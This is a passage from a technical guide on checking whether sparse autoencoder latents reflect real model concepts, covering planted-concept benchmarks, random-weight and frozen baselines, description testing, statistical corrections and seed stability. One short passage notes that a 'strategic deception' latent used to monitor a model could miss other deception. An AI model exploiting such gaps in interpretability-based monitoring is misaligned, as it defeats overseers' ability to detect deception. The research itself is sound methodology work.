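Recovery is the share of planted concepts that have a matching latent. A researcher with a candidate latent instead needs the share of latents that have a matching concept. Each dictionary here had as many latents as there were planted concepts, so if each recovered concept matched only one latent, more than 90% of the latents in the three weaker dictionaries matched no planted concept.

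The candidate's frequency matters too. If recovery depended on frequency alone, a recovery rate of 8% would put the frequency cutoff at about one input in 35, and TopK's 43% would put it at about one in 1,100. More training data might lower both cutoffs. But a concept that nobody has named may well be rare, and these SAEs missed the rare concepts.

### A more realistic test, and what it leaves out

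Unlike the planted concepts in that test, real concepts are not independent of one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in trees. A concept like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is, while siblings such as "dog" and "bird" exclude each other. They also added weaker correlations and made some concepts much more frequent than others. On average, 34 concepts are active at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for large models probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

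The researchers treated each latent as a detector for the planted concept it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained some information that the SAEs failed to separate.

Good reconstruction again didn't mean that an SAE had found the planted concepts. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained more variance than any other type of SAE but recovered the planted concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. With fewer dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap more, which gives a flexible encoder more ways to combine the wrong ones.

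Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this benchmark. With an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a planted direction and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. The two teams used different recovery measures and trained their SAEs separately, which may explain why Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and last in the other. Either way, the architecture alone is a poor guide to how well a dictionary recovers concepts, so a researcher should run the planted test with the same training code and settings that produced the candidate.

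Researchers can also use the benchmark to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs on it and added a perfect dictionary built from the planted directions. Sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few latents, ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation with true recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents used. But the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on a score for removing misleading associations, such as the link between a profession and a gender. Automated interpretability, the score researchers rely on most when a concept has no labels, couldn't be checked this way because planted directions have no texts to describe.

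Planted data also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list "unknown unknowns" among the limits of their benchmark, and note that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they correlate. Every planted concept is a single direction, while some real ones may be curves or planes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested such a case by confining planted concepts to a low-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the space but divided it into different latents on each training run.

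Korznikov and colleagues' recovery rates can't be read as upper limits for real models. They argue that a more realistic test could only be harder than theirs. That is plausible for correlations, but their planted directions are also unusually close together, which can make them harder to recover. By a rough calculation, the average planted direction has a neighbour at a cosine similarity of about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

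These tests also involve no model. Nothing computes with the planted directions, so recovering them doesn't show whether a network *uses* what an SAE finds. Failure is more informative than success, because there is little reason to trust a method on a real network if it can't find concepts that are straight lines by construction.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

The second kind of calibration uses real text but removes what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and got clearly worse latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

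They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looked different every time.

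For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at nearly every layer. The control stayed close to 0.5, which shows that the procedure wasn't giving high scores indiscriminately. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits the earlier one-layer result. Explained variance was similar for the trained and random versions.

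The latents in the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so most latents were responding to one or a few tokens. Such latents earn high scores because they are easy to describe and predict.

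One possible explanation is that the text already has the right structure and a random network preserves it. If an input x is a sparse combination z of some directions D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying a sparse combination of directions by a weight matrix W gives the same sparse combination of new directions, which an SAE could find whether W was trained or random. Real networks do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments a random two-layer network also kept the sparse structure of its input. When the input was pure noise, the network made its output easier to describe with few latents, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. The researchers did not determine which effect dominates in language models.

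Heap and colleagues also don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. Their result is about averages over latents, and a good average can hide the difference between a latent that responds to the word *make* and one that responds to broken promises. The result also may not hold outside language. Earlier work on chess models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because its meaningful units, such as words, are already sparse in the input, which need not be true of a useful chess concept like a fork.

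### Structure in the data or structure in the model

A random network can't have learned any concepts, so everything an SAE finds there comes from the text or the architecture. An SAE could pick up the same kind of structure in a trained network, where it would be much harder to distinguish from learned concepts.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical model that was never trained on Wikipedia. If researchers train an SAE on that model's activations on Wikipedia text, the SAE will probably return latents for citation syntax or for the site's neutral style. Those latents would describe the activations correctly, but they would reflect the Wikipedia text, since nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for either one. In a second example, about games of Risk and Civilization, an SAE might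 return a "strategic deception" latent because all the deception in those games looks alike, while the model relies on a broader representation of power dynamics. Anyone who used the latent to monitor the model would miss other kinds of deception.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the *activations*, which help describe their statistics, from features of the *model*, which its computations use. Suppose a model stores every place as a latitude and a longitude and uses only those two numbers to reason about geography. Most texts mention the same few hundred cities, so the activations form clusters, and a sparse dictionary may well have one latent for Paris and another for Lagos. Both latents would be accurate and easy to name, but the model wouldn't use either of them in its calculations at that point.

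How often this happens is an empirical question. Training a model to predict text encourages it to learn the regularities of that text, so the model is likely, though not certain, to use a concept that is common in the data. In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one coauthor agreed that the argument isn't conclusive but maintained that activations can contain structure the model doesn't use. A decomposition based only on activations can't distinguish that structure from structure the model does use.

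This argument challenges the use claim but not the structure claim. The post about Wikipedia proposes a good test, in which someone is given five real latents and five made-up ones with similar properties and has to say which are real without access to the dataset. If the model treats its own concepts in a special way, its weights or its responses to interventions should show which latents are real. A score based only on which texts activate a latent can't pass this test.

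### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. Fixing either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values shows how much the usual scores depend on learning them. They used three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder trains normally.
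- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions are random and never change, while the activity thresholds and the decoder train normally.

The experiments covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents. The team trained every SAE on 500 million tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

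| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing tasks cover properties such as sentiment and profession, and random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

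Automated interpretability scores were similarly close. In a single run with 200 latents per SAE, the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. One latent from these baselines was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which gives no hint that the dictionary was partly random.

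Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores can't show that an SAE has learned a meaningful decomposition. In their summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. But the baseline figures come from different decoders, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on probing.

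The totally frozen versions fell furthest behind on reconstruction. The frozen decoder in the table also had an advantage, because its directions were drawn to match the spread of the real activations. With evenly spread random directions, explained variance was only 0.430, close to the 0.41 that the earlier calculation predicts for 160 active latents out of 73,728 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. For the Llama dictionary, the calculation predicts 0.30, and the measured value was 0.268. Real activations aren't evenly spread, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the large number of directions accounts for most of the variance this baseline explains. The trained SAE explained much more, at 0.852.

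Causal editing scores have to be read differently because they average two things: whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. On layer 12, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. The trained SAE scored just 0.512 on layer 19 and 0.533 on Llama. The baselines came close to it in those two cases because it did little better than an edit that does nothing.

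The frozen decoder does compete on probing, partly because probing uses only the latents' activations, and the encoder that produces them was still trained. The test also picks the best latent for each property out of tens of thousands, and some of those will fit by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence about a latent's direction, which a researcher needs for steering.

### How much freedom the soft-frozen decoder has

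The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline behind the most striking comparisons, so the argument depends on how random it is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point. But if a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along its random start r, Pythagoras leaves

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

for everything else. The latent can use all of that for a real direction f, giving 0.8r + 0.6f if the two are perpendicular. Its cosine similarity with f is then 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. By that standard, a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal.

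Several latents together can match f more closely than one can. If four of them have the same f component but unrelated random parts, their sum contains 2.4 of f and only about 1.6 of random material, because the random parts mostly cancel. The cosine similarity with f rises to 0.83. Nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs work this way, but the constraint allows it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within 0.8 of a given real direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a soft-frozen latent that matches an arbitrary concept almost exactly, but not a partial match, which may be enough for a good score. Similarly, the planted test showed that wrong directions can still score well on explained variance.

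Their own follow-up helps to separate the two readings. They tightened the limit to 0.9 and then 0.95, which leaves components of 0.44 and 0.31 free to learn. Adding the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start completes the series:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Free component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
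| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The researchers take the stability of probing and causal editing down to 0.95 as support for their thesis. That seems right for probing, since removing the remaining freedom did no harm. But causal editing and reconstruction drop most between 0.95 and 1. A learned component of only 0.31 accounted for much of their performance, so the good scores before that drop aren't evidence that learned directions are unnecessary.

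The choice of 0.8 came from observing one JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still near their random starts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that an early plateau in reconstruction can be misleading, since directions can evidently keep improving long after it. In a small network trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by about epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until it was 2.44 times the level expected from random dictionaries.

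*Sanity Checks* still supports the narrower conclusion that a high interpretability or probing score doesn't show that the model uses a latent's direction, because SAEs with largely random directions get similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They hypothesize that these SAEs score well because the encoder can select effectively from a random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. They haven't tested transcoders or crosscoders (SAEs trained on several layers or several models at once), and they don't claim that the same gaps would appear there.

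### Choosing a baseline and judging the gap

Each baseline removes one thing, so the choice depends on what might be wrong with the candidate.

| Doubt | Baseline | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The method may not recover concepts this rare | Planted concepts with the same number of dimensions, dictionary size and L0 | The share of latents at the candidate's frequency that match a planted direction |
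| The pattern may come from the text or the architecture | The same model with random weights | Whether any latent there is active on the same tokens |
| The scoring procedure may reward anything | The trained model fed with noise | Whether scores fall to chance |
| Any direction might have served as well | Frozen decoder | Reconstruction and causal editing |
| Any activation pattern might have looked meaningful | Frozen encoder | Interpretability and probing |

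The planted test comes first because it needs no language model and can quickly rule out a set of training settings. Generating data and training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor. If few latents match planted concepts that occur about as often as the candidate, the researcher should change the settings before continuing.

Heap and colleagues showed that the average score over all latents is the wrong thing to compare in the random-weights baseline, so the researcher should look for the candidate latent itself. One example is the earlier latent for apologies that shift the fault to the listener. If an SAE trained on the random model also has a latent that is active on "sorry" followed by "you", the wording is enough to explain the pattern. The trained model may still use the latent, but its existence is no longer evidence that training produced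 it. The researcher can also try the version of the baseline that keeps the trained embeddings. A latent that appears only in that version may reflect word meanings stored at the input, without further processing by the model.

The frozen baselines should share the candidate SAE's data, settings and random starting values wherever possible. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three baselines with several seeds and comparing each score separately instead of looking for an overall pass or fail. A soft-frozen decoder helps show how scores change as its directions are allowed to move further from their starting values, but a dictionary that only matches its scores could still be better than random.

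A gap between two scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds and multiplied the standard deviation by 3.93 to get the smallest credible difference between two single scores. On a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, this threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.012 for probing with five, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on one-latent probing was 0.029, which is below the 0.035 threshold and so could be noise.

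Those thresholds assume a fixed SAE, and retraining adds more variation. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained SAE's standard deviation across three seeds was 0.026 for one-latent probing and 0.049 for causal editing. If two methods each have three seeds and vary this much, the gap between them must be at least 0.06 for probing and 0.11 for causal editing to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.166 in causal editing exceeds that threshold. A smaller gap may still be real, because only large differences are detectable with three seeds, so it doesn't prove that two methods are equal.

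Researchers also have to judge the gap between a trained SAE and a baseline relative to the lowest meaningful score, which is about 0.5 for both probing and causal editing. If the trained SAE scores only 0.512, comparing it with a baseline can't be informative, and they need a different task or layer.

Even a large gap only shows that the dictionary as a whole beats the baseline. For a single candidate, the useful comparison is with the range of scores of individual baseline latents. An interpretability score of 0.75 is weak evidence when roughly 30% of latents with a random encoder score above 0.7. If the candidate stood out in a search through 70,000 latents, it should be compared with the best latents from an equally large search of the baseline, because a search that large will find impressive matches by chance.

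## Checking the description of one candidate among thousands

Even when a latent stands out from its baselines, its description may fit only the kind of text the researcher happened to look at. Testing the description on more varied text can reveal this. The latent may also have stood out by luck, because the search covered tens of thousands of them. The researcher can check for this by testing the latent on data that wasn't used in the search.

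### One neuron, three meanings

The best-documented case of a misleading sample involves BERT, a Google language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a sample of online novels showed a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The model was the same each time, and anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron the wrong name.

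To see how common this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether it contained top sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just seeing patterns in any group of sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which the model has no particular reason to use. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

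Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each source occupies its own region of the space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along *any* direction are therefore often similar. Another source has different sentences at its edge, so it gives a different pattern. The annotators' habits also contributed, as one found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

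Some directions kept the same meaning across sources. The researchers sorted the sentences in each source by a neuron's value and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent. In any single source, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources, but that is well above the roughly 0.06% expected if the sources were unrelated. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find such directions.

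An SAE latent is inactive on most text, which may make it less prone to this illusion than a BERT neuron, but the choice of text still matters. In November 2026, after the company Goodfire reported that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the result was based on. The post suggests testing such claims on unusual text, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

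### Counting two kinds of error

A description predicts when a latent will be active, and it can go wrong in two ways. *Recall* is the share of the latent's activating texts that the description covers. *Precision* is the share of the texts covered by the description on which the latent is active. (Studies that treat the latent as a detector for a known concept swap the two names.)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example. A unit in an image model activates on pets, and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column shows the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

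| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at pictures that activate the unit is measuring recall, and can't tell from recall alone whether the unit represents "animal" or "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 common scores by randomly deleting half of a concept's correct labels and, separately, by adding wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five passed, including F1 and the overlap score in the table. Correlation passed on the full dataset but failed on the mixture of top-activating and random texts that OpenAI used for its original scores.

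*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows why that mixture fails. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used only five top texts and five random ones, so the error about "2001" shows up only if a random text contains it. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. The paper therefore used sentences written to fit each description. For 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method, average precision was only 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

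### Texts designed to break a description

Better tests include texts that activate the latent weakly, which a description based on the strongest examples often misses, and texts that almost fit the description. The research group EleutherAI suggested looking for these near-misses among texts that activate another latent with a similar decoder direction.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both ideas. For each latent, a language model writes a description from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different language model then predicts the latent's activity on up to 50 active texts from across the range, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 inactive texts on which a neighbouring latent fires. The test texts come from separate articles.

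For a single candidate, a researcher can write near-misses by hand. One example is the latent for apologies that shift the blame to the listener. "I'm sorry, you were right" keeps the wording but accepts the blame, while "It's a pity you took it that way" shifts the blame without saying sorry. A latent that activates on the first sentence but not the second is probably responding to the wording. EleutherAI has a cruder check for latents that respond to single tokens. It places the token among 19 random ones and tests whether the latent still activates.

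Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran near-miss tests on latents that other researchers might have named "reasoning". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text, and inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent into ordinary text. This measurably raised the activity of 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, though some of these rises were small. In the three main models, 23 to 66% of the latents had a large rise, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

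Ma and colleagues put 248 of the remaining latents through a harder test. A language model guessed what each latent responded to, then had up to ten rounds to write texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning texts that didn't. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". This is strong evidence against naming a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, though Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many latents. The test is also so strict that a good description with a few exceptions might fail it. Anyone who uses it on a new candidate should also try it on latents whose meanings are well established, to see how often good descriptions pass.

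When a latent doesn't activate on a text that fits its description, the problem could be either the description or the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test the latent without using its description. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked for ten more like them. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it.

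In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. They tested these on new texts written to resemble each latent's activating examples. Of the 1,347 latents, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated the texts that had failed to activate a latent nearly as similar to the originals as real activating texts were, so the failures seem to come from the latents rather than the texts. The problem may be worse for rare latents, which weren't tested, since the study left out any latent with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. Low sensitivity means that a latent's name is broader than what the latent detects, but it doesn't prove that the concept is an artifact, because absorption can leave similar gaps in a latent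 for a real concept.

### Seventy-four hits by chance

Suppose a researcher takes a dictionary of 73,728 latents and tests each one for a link with some property of the text, such as whether an annoyed reply follows. The researcher keeps every latent with a p-value below 0.001, which a latent with no link would reach about once in 1,000 tests. If none of the latents has any link to the property, the expected number of hits is still

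73,728 × 0.001 ≈ 74

A search that returns 100 hits may therefore have found very little.

Interpretability scores have the same problem. If the judge flipped a coin for each of *SAEBench*'s 14 test texts, it would have a 15 in 16,384 chance, or about 0.0009, of getting at least 13 right. If the descriptions of all 73,728 latents were worthless, about 68 would still score 93% or better. A researcher who browses a dictionary until something looks interesting is doing the same kind of search without counting how many latents they checked.

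Testing on new data rules out most descriptions that passed by luck. If the researcher tested those 68 descriptions on 14 new texts, an average of 0.06 would get at least 13 right again. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides its data at the start, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to interpret latents and 20% to test the interpretations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, also sets its rules for accepting a candidate in advance. If a description fails and the researcher rewrites it to fit the results, the new version has to be tested on another set of new texts.

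Splitting one collection of text doesn't protect against the BERT illusion, because both parts share the same peculiarities. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the song pattern in half of the Quora questions, the other half would probably have confirmed it. At least some of the confirmation texts should come from another source.

A researcher who wants to keep a whole list of latents needs a stricter cutoff. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/73,728, or about 0.0000007. That makes even one false hit unlikely but discards many real ones. The *false discovery rate* is a looser standard, defined as the expected share of false hits among everything on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values and finding the longest list whose weakest member satisfies

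p ≤ (length of list × target rate) / number of tests

With a target of 10%, a list of 300 latents is acceptable if the 300th p-value is no higher than 300 × 0.1/73,728, or about 0.0004. Around 30 latents, a tenth of the list, would pass that cutoff by chance. The 10% rate applies to the list as a whole. The latent that the researcher finds most intriguing may be more likely than the rest to be a chance result, because a chance association need not match a familiar category and so may look like a new one.

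Passing a statistical test also doesn't establish what a latent does. *Null Controls* linked each latent to the next word most overrepresented when the latent was active. The test correctly rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless latents. But removing one of the most strongly linked latents harmed the prediction of its linked word in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for similarly active control latents.

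### Fake copies as a control group

Testing latents one at a time also can't distinguish a latent that carries information from one that tends to be active alongside it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *Model-X knockoffs*, a statistical method that compares each latent with a fake copy of it. The experiment used the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activity.

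A copy should have the same average and variance as its original and the same correlations with all the other latents, but its construction must not use the sentiment labels. If X holds the activations with their averages subtracted, and Σ holds the covariances between latents, the copies are

X̃ = X(I − sΣ⁻¹) + noise

plus the original averages. The first term keeps part of what the latents have in common, and the noise restores the variance that this removes. The number *s* controls how far each copy departs from its original. For uncorrelated latents with a variance of 1, *s* could be 1, and the copies would be pure noise. If two latents are nearly duplicates, *s* has to be small, so the copies closely resemble the originals and the test loses most of its power.

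A simple classifier then predicts sentiment from all 512 originals and all 512 copies. Each latent's score is

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

If a latent adds nothing, its copy is as likely to get the larger weight as the original is. Useless latents therefore fall equally often on both sides of zero, and the number with very negative scores shows how many useless ones to expect among the very positive. The cutoff is the smallest *t* for which

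(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a cutoff of 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

"Real" here means only that a latent helps to predict the sentiment of film reviews when the other 511 latents are available. A good latent for legal citations would fail this test. To use the method on an unnamed candidate, a researcher would first have to choose something for it to predict, such as the annoyed reply.

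The other 75% of the latents may still carry a sentiment signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. A latent can miss the cutoff because its effect is small or because another latent carries the same information. The claim that at most 10% of the 129 are false is also too strong, because the method limits the average share of false latents over many repetitions, not the share in any one list.

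Even that average depends on the copies being statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar builds the copies from bell-curve noise, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent was active on only 5% of the sentences, but its copy would be nonzero on nearly all of them. The 10% figure is therefore only approximate.

The method also needs more texts than latents, which is why Enkhbayar tested so few. That leaves out rare latents, which may well represent an unnamed concept. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that researchers generally can't determine the effect of changing a latent from activations and outputs on natural text, no matter how carefully they control errors in selecting latents.

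### The dead salmon and explicit alternatives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found locations in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict what was in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for their number.

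Méloux and colleagues apply the lesson to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and searched its layers for correlations with sentiment. Several correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. As with the salmon, a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them.

A correction doesn't help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose stating an alternative explanation, building networks in which it is true, and repeating the whole analysis on them. With B such networks, the p-value is

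(1 + number of networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

They applied this test to classifiers that read sentiment from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the researchers could not distinguish the results at any layer from those of 100 randomly reinitialized models. The test can also support a finding, as it did when they predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were clearly better than those from versions that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else.

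Twenty networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, which is adequate for one candidate chosen in advance. A search through 73,728 latents would need about 1.5 million networks to reach the Bonferroni threshold. The researcher can instead treat the entire search as a single test by running it on each of the 20 networks and recording the best latent from each. If the real candidate scores higher than all 20 of these, the p-value is 0.048, which already accounts for the size of the search. This requires training an SAE on every network, so confirming one candidate on fresh data usually takes less compute.

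An alternative can also be narrower than fully random weights. Reinitializing one block of layers tests whether the pattern depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained model can show whether the pattern was present early in training. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, so a researcher can browse a dictionary before choosing a claim to test.

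They see a deeper problem than missing corrections or weak baselines. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well, like the two pairs of latents that both rebuild the activation (1, 1, 0). If the model always activates the two concepts together, more text and stricter thresholds can't show which pair it uses.

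## Retraining with other seeds and dictionary sizes

When an activation has two equally good explanations, a single SAE returns only one, with no sign that the other exists. Training another SAE with a different seed can reveal the alternative. The seed sets the SAE's random starting weights and does not affect the model being studied, so a latent that appears with one seed but not with others depends partly on chance. It may still be one valid description of something real.

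### Matching latents between runs

The researcher trains several SAEs on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only the seed. Latents come out in a different order each time, so latent 500 in one run has no connection with latent 500 in the next. Researchers usually match latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

Nearest matching pairs each old latent with the most similar new one, even if several old latents share a match. One-to-one matching uses each new latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. Suppose old latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with new latent X and 0.2 with Y, while old latent B has 0.8 with X and 0.3 with Y. Nearest matching pairs both A and B with X, and both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with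 Y, because that gives a total of 1.2 instead of 1.0, so B fails the threshold with a similarity of 0.3.

The choice rarely matters in large dictionaries. In tests on GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that passed under the two rules. Nearest matching is simpler for a single candidate, and the result is a fraction:

reappearance rate = reruns that contain a match / all reruns

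A latent with a match above 0.7 in 19 of 20 reruns has an estimated match rate of 0.95, but that estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to almost 1. Three matches in three reruns give an even rougher estimate, because a latent with a true match rate of 0.37 has a 5% chance of matching in all three.

Whether a latent counts as stable can depend on the similarity threshold. Suppose the best match had a similarity between 0.72 and 0.79 in those 19 reruns and 0.60 in the other. The latent's reappearance rate would be 95% at a threshold of 0.7 but zero at 0.8. The usual threshold of 0.7 is a convention. It is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, which leaves plenty of room for a difference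 in meaning. Reporting the rate at several thresholds is therefore safer.

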